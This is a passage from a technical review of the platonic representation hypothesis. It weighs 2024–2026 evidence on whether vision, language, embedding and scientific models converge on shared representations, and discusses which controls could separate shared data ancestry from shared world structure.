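$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

In a made-up case, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

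Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Networks still became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the platonic one, since networks that matched in their whole geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods.

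The word "local" is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways, since it covers the whole set of items and also depends on numerical similarities. To separate these, the paper joins all the items in each representation into a tree with the smallest possible total length, and counts the links that two trees share. Although the trees span the whole set, this agreement survived the correction and generally rose with model capacity. When the lengths of shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened. Networks seem to agree much more on which items belong together, both locally and across the whole set, than on how far apart the items are.

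Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ordering the possible standards of agreement. The platonic claim is at the top of their ordering, while its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is near the bottom.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 pictures, so they needn't be very similar to the original. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that two networks can choose the same neighbours in such a small set because there is nothing closer to choose. In a larger set, their choices may differ and still be reasonable. A vision network may match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language network matches its caption with one about the same model of car.

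Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among more items. The scores below are for one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA.

| Items to choose from | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. But identical representations would agree regardless of the set's size, and pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large sets. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set, agreement between vision and language remained stable as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. They add that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues call local are themselves coarse.

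Huh and colleagues had suggested that missing information in the captions might explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure. It reached only 51% to 58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances. Language models agreed closely with one another about fine detail within a category, and so did vision models. The remaining gap therefore seems to come at least partly from how each kind of model arranges information.

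The trend of alignment rising with ability is also less certain than it was in 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, measuring ability with tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. On these tests, recent models did not follow the line fitted to the original models. The line predicted the recent models' alignment worse than their average would have. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and a test of text prediction.

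*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the captions. The paper compares 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. The correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people wrote for another set of pictures. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Alignment did not correlate significantly with ability in mathematics, which has less to do with what pictures show.

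These results show that the trend still holds for some newer models, but Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pictures, so the results don't address the objection about larger sets. The best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on good captions, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind.

### What remains unexplained

The ancestry reading explains well why models' representations are most similar when they learned from the same kind of data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vision models from overlapping collections of images. It explains less well why language and vision models share broad categories. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels, so it can't have learned the distinction between dogs and cars from anyone's words. People did choose what to photograph, but dogs would still look different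 from cars if they had chosen otherwise.

The environment reading easily explains why networks converge on broad categories, since almost any task involving dogs and cars rewards telling them apart. It has more trouble explaining why they don't converge as well on fine detail. Bosch and colleagues can answer that pixels and words impose different constraints, but that means giving up the idea that all capable networks are heading for one representation. If a network's data and task determine how it arranges the details, agreement between two language models about those details may reflect text more than the world.

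Architecture may account for some of the agreement under either reading. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models that read text in one direction were more similar to each other by CKA than any was to a model whose encoder reads in both directions. The neighbour score did not separate that model from the other three. The study describes the convergence among most of its models as closer to shared training-data statistics than to a platonic abstraction, but leaves the question open.

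The later measurements also don't match the 2024 proof. In the proof's idealised world, the dot products of the two learners differ only by a constant, which cancels out when they are converted into distances, so the distances should match exactly. In real networks, distances agree least. This may be because images and text lose different information about the world, or because most language models learn by predicting the next token instead of by contrasting pairs. Gröger and colleagues say "the key open question" is why neighbourhoods converge while global geometry does not.

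## Convergence between models trained on different data

Two vision models trained on the same dataset may agree only because both learned its quirks. If they were trained on separate datasets, a quirk explains the agreement only if both datasets have it. If one model was trained on pictures and the other on text, habits peculiar to photographers or writers can't explain the agreement. Quanta Magazine ranks the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis in this order, from weakest to strongest.

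The ranking depends on the datasets being connected only through the world they describe, but separate datasets can contain copies of the same text or come from people with the same habits.

### Swapping layers between image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, compared networks trained on the same data and networks trained on different data. They replaced the first few layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, with layers from another network. They joined the two parts with a stitching layer, a linear map trained to convert the other network's features into the form AlexNet's remaining layers take as input. If the hybrid still classifies well, the two networks' early layers carry similar information in compatible forms.

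The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each hybrid got wrong. The unmodified AlexNet got 43% wrong.

| Layers replaced | Donor trained on ImageNet | Donor trained on Places | Donor trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable regardless of the donor's training data. At the fifth layer, performance fell by 22 points with a donor trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and by 7 points with one trained on ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that early layers are generic codes for images and later ones are more specific to the task. Places differs from ImageNet in both its images and its labels, so either could explain the larger drop.

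The networks did not use the same coordinates. Without a trained stitching layer, the hybrids got more than 99% of the pictures wrong. That layer was trained on ImageNet pictures, so it may also have compensated for some differences between the networks. According to *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026), later researchers stitched together networks with different architectures and training methods, and calculated translations directly from "anchors", inputs that both networks process.

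### Translating between text embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate without such pairs. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, works as follows:

1. Model A embeds a million passages, and model B embeds a million different passages.
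2. A translator network maps both sets of vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space.
3. Another network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
4. Training also penalises the translator if a vector changes on a round trip between the two spaces, or if translation distorts the similarities between passages.

To test it, the team translated a passage's vector into the other model's space and found the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors there. The table shows how often the nearest vector belonged to the same passage.

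| Translation | Without vec2vec | With vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% |

GTE, E5 and Stella matched without any translation. All three are built on BERT, an older language model, and networks initialized separately would rarely use the same coordinates. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) confirms that E5 started from BERT's trained weights. The match among these three is therefore probably homology in the ordinary sense, and provides little evidence about convergence.

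The other pairs are more interesting because GTR and Granite have different starting points. Jha and colleagues take successful translation within these pairs as evidence for a "strong" platonic hypothesis, which says that networks with the same objective and kind of data, but different datasets and architectures, converge on a space that a translator can learn without paired examples. Readers can check how different the datasets were in descriptions of the models. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (Ni, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes GTR, the review *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) describes GTE, and IBM's *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) describes Granite.

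| Model | Starting point | Some of its training text | Trained on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | BERT | Reddit, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, Common Crawl | Yes |
| GTE | BERT | Common Crawl, ClueWeb, MS MARCO | Yes |
| GTR | T5 | Reddit, Stack Overflow, MS MARCO | Yes, by default |
| Granite | IBM's own multilingual model | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, scientific papers | Yes |

Jha and colleagues trained and tested vec2vec on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. All four models had probably been trained on it already, although Ni and colleagues sometimes mention only MS MARCO, another set of search queries, when they describe GTR's final training. The models' training data differed in how each developer mixed the sources. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) lists many of the same sources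 as standard training material for such models.

IBM left MS MARCO out of Granite's training data because the dataset's licence covers only research, yet translations between Granite and the other models worked about as well as any. This difference in the data serves as a partial control, and it suggests that two models don't both need to be trained on MS MARCO for translation between them to work.

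On unfamiliar text, when translating between models with different starting points, vec2vec found the right tweet among 800 in 53% to 100% of cases. It found the right medical record among 8,192 in only 1% to 60% of cases, though even the worst pair of models did far better than chance. Translations into CLIP, which learned from captioned images, succeeded at most 35% of the time on ordinary Natural Questions text.

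The drop on medical records could mean that the models represent text less similarly when it was rare in their training data. But the translator wasn't trained on any medical vectors, so the models may represent medical text similarly in a way the translator hadn't learned to translate. Training vec2vec on medical records would help separate these explanations. To test the larger claim, researchers would have to train the embedding models themselves on corpora with no documents in common.

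### Two languages with no words in common

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, invented the languages, so they could control the overlap completely. Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol at the top of a tree. Rules expand that symbol into two, then each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, producing 16 visible tokens. Each symbol has four possible expansions, and the researchers drew the rules at random.

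The researchers made pairs of languages that share the upper levels of rules but have different rules and symbols below. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree, which each language's lower rules expand into its own tokens. They varied the number of shared levels from one to three, out of four.

In one experiment, they trained one network on language A and a separately started network on language B, and gave each its own version of 2,048 sentences. They measured similarity mainly by information imbalance. For each sentence $n$, find its nearest neighbour $j_A(n)$ in network A, and let $r_B$ be that neighbour's rank by closeness in network B. Then

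$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n, j_A(n)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences. If the nearest neighbour in A is on average the 100th nearest in B, the imbalance is about 0.10. Unrelated networks score about 1. The researchers averaged the two directions, and the neighbour score gave similar results.

The networks had little in common near the input, became most alike in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output. The more rules the languages shared, the more alike the middle layers were.

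A smaller made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose that both languages have hidden symbols P, Q and R, and that Q often follows P but R never does. Language A writes P as "ka lo" or "mi tu", and language B writes it as "zeb ron" or "fip gar". A network trained only on language A predicts better if it treats "ka lo" and "mi tu" alike, because the same words follow both. A network trained only on language B likewise predicts better if it groups "zeb ron" with "fip gar". Each network develops an internal state for P, so sentences with P in the same position tend to be neighbours in both networks.

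Doshi and colleagues worked this out exactly. The best possible predictor infers hidden symbols upward from the tokens it has seen, then works back down to predict the next token. They built theoretical networks whose successive layers hold the steps of this calculation, and the similarity between trained networks followed much the same curve as in the theoretical ones. Networks learn these rules from the bottom up. In the tests where one network learned both languages, the two languages' representations became similar only once training had reached the first level the languages share.

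In the main experiments, however, the researchers replaced 10% of the phrases in each language with the other language's version, so each network was trained on some of the other's tokens. When they repeated the experiments without mixing, the similarity remained, but its pattern across layers better fit a shorter calculation, which predicts the closest match in the next-to-last layer. Similarity in the middle layers therefore occurs mainly with mixed corpora, while similarity without shared tokens probably occurs later in the network.

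Mixing had a larger effect on whether a network that learned both languages represented them in the same directions, which neighbour scores can't detect. A linear classifier trained to read a hidden symbol from sentences in language A worked on language B only if the network's training text mixed the languages, and rarer mixing required proportionally more text. The classifier failed to transfer without mixing because the network arranged the two languages similarly but in different directions.

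### Is a common generator an ancestor?

Neither network in the unmixed experiment could have copied anything from the other's corpus. The similarity comes from the upper rules, which generated both corpora. These rules came from a random number generator, and the sentences aren't about anything, though Doshi and colleagues interpret the rules as the meaning that a sentence and its translation share. Networks trained on separate corpora can therefore be similar even when the text doesn't describe a world, provided that the same process generated both corpora.

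Natural languages can have a common generator for different reasons. French and Italian have similar grammar partly because both descend from Latin, but both have words for rain because it rains in France and Italy. Only the shared grammar counts as ancestry under the earlier criterion, which requires that a later learner copy what an earlier one produced. Similarity between a French model and an Italian model could come from either source, and a synthetic grammar can't be used to measure how much comes from each. Even where both languages inherited a rule from Latin, each network has to develop its own representation of it, as each young songbird develops its own brain circuits.

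Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used a more world-like generator, the positions of 5,075 real cities. The networks were never given coordinates, only questions and answers about numbered cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle that three of them form. There were seven such tasks, each providing a different kind of training data about the same map.

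Networks trained on a single task often arranged the cities very differently. Those trained on distances arranged them in threads, and those trained on angles in a flat sheet. Yet all were accurate at their own task, except those trained only to predict whether two lines cross, which failed to learn. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. In some layers, their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85.

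The map was the same for all the networks, but they agreed only when they also had to meet several demands that the map could satisfy together. This supports the multitask scaling hypothesis and fits the environment reading well. However, the networks also had the same architecture and city numbers, and Park notes that a full test of the platonic hypothesis would have to vary the architecture too.

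### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models in chemistry and biology should be a good test of whether the world causes convergence, since the properties of atoms don't depend on what people write about them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of characters, some take the positions of atoms in space, and others work with protein sequences or structures. A few are general language models.

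On a variant of the neighbour score, models that read molecules as strings agreed with models that use atomic positions more than any pair of language and vision models had in the work of Huh and colleagues. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so a molecule's string conveys most of the information in its atomic positions. This is unusually close to the ideal case in the 2024 proof, where both kinds of data preserve everything about an event. Protein sequence and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of small-molecule models.

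On materials, models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model. But training data also strongly influenced similarity. An eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to another eSEN model trained on different data. On familiar materials, the weak models were also unlike one another.

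Most models had been trained on little that resembled the large molecules in another dataset, OMol25. They predicted the energies of these molecules poorly, and nearly all collapsed onto low-information representations. These representations were more alike across the whole dataset than those of familiar materials, but their local neighbourhoods matched less well. The models now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models don't yet encode truly universal structure.

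Agreement can therefore mean that models have all missed the same things. In biological terms, the resemblance on unfamiliar molecules comes mostly from common machinery, as with the untrained language models described earlier.

MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but did not converge with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had settled on a narrow solution, because the model closest to the consensus did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader test. However, MACE-OFF was also trained on a different dataset, so its difference from the other models may partly reflect training data they had in common.

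All but one of the materials models were trained on at least one of the datasets OMat24, MPTrj and sAlex. The energies in these datasets were calculated using density functional theory, a method for modelling how electrons behave, with an approximation called PBE. If PBE is wrong about some class of materials, every model trained on those energies tends to learn the same error. MACE-OFF's training energies came from a different approximation. The string models were not trained on such energies, so PBE can't easily explain why they agree with the others.

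*Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result, in which researchers at Imperial College London used anchor arrangements of atoms to map seven independently developed models into one space that preserved trends across the periodic table. Independently developed models can still share training data, since datasets such as OMat24 and MPTrj are widely used.

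### What still connects separate corpora

In each of these cases, the datasets had some connection besides describing the same world. Text and photographs are usually connected through people. Researchers could at least partly remove several of these connections.

| Connection | Possible control |
|---|---|
| People wrote captions while looking at the pictures | Remove captions from the training text, and test with descriptions by people who never saw the pictures |
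| People chose what to photograph | Train on pictures from fixed cameras that record at random times |
| Text was copied or translated between websites | Remove matching passages from both corpora, including translations |
| Another model wrote or scored some of the data | Leave out generated text and training on another model's scores |

Captions can affect both training and testing. Even if a vision model was trained without captions, the test may still compare it with a language model only on what captioners chose to mention. A better test might pair photographs of birds taken automatically with entries from a field guide. If the models still agreed, a defender of the environment reading could point to the birds as the common cause, while a defender of the ancestry reading would have to appeal to something broader, such as the way people divide birds into kinds. If the agreement disappeared,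 both sides could accept that the earlier scores probably depended on captions.

Training a vision model on pictures from fixed cameras would be a harder test of the ancestry reading. No photographer would have centred the subject or left out the dull parts of the scene, so the model would have hardly any earlier learner to copy, although people would still have designed and placed the cameras. If the model agreed with language models as much as ordinary vision models do, human choice of subjects could hardly be the main cause. If it agreed less, those choices may have been part of what training required of both kinds of model. Agreement might also be lower because the pictures contain less information, so researchers would need to match the number and variety of objects in the two sets of pictures.

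Copying is the closest of these connections to collateral evolution, because both corpora draw on the same older passages. Copying is sometimes deliberate. *Granite Embedding Models* describes training on machine translations of Stack Exchange and on queries that other language models wrote for Wikipedia paragraphs. If two models became much less alike after researchers removed such material, shared ancestry would be a natural explanation. The experiment without mixing suggests that some neighbourhood agreement would survive if the languages had a common underlying structure. Comparing languages with no known common ancestor would help show whether that structure came from an older language or from what people talk about.

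Disagreement between networks would be harder to interpret than agreement. In most of Park's single-task networks, a linear classifier could recover the cities' coordinates even though the networks arranged the cities differently. Two networks can therefore encode the same coordinates and still have a low similarity score. Before concluding that the world had not shaped both networks, researchers would need to check what each had learned about it, for example by trying to decode known facts from each one separately.
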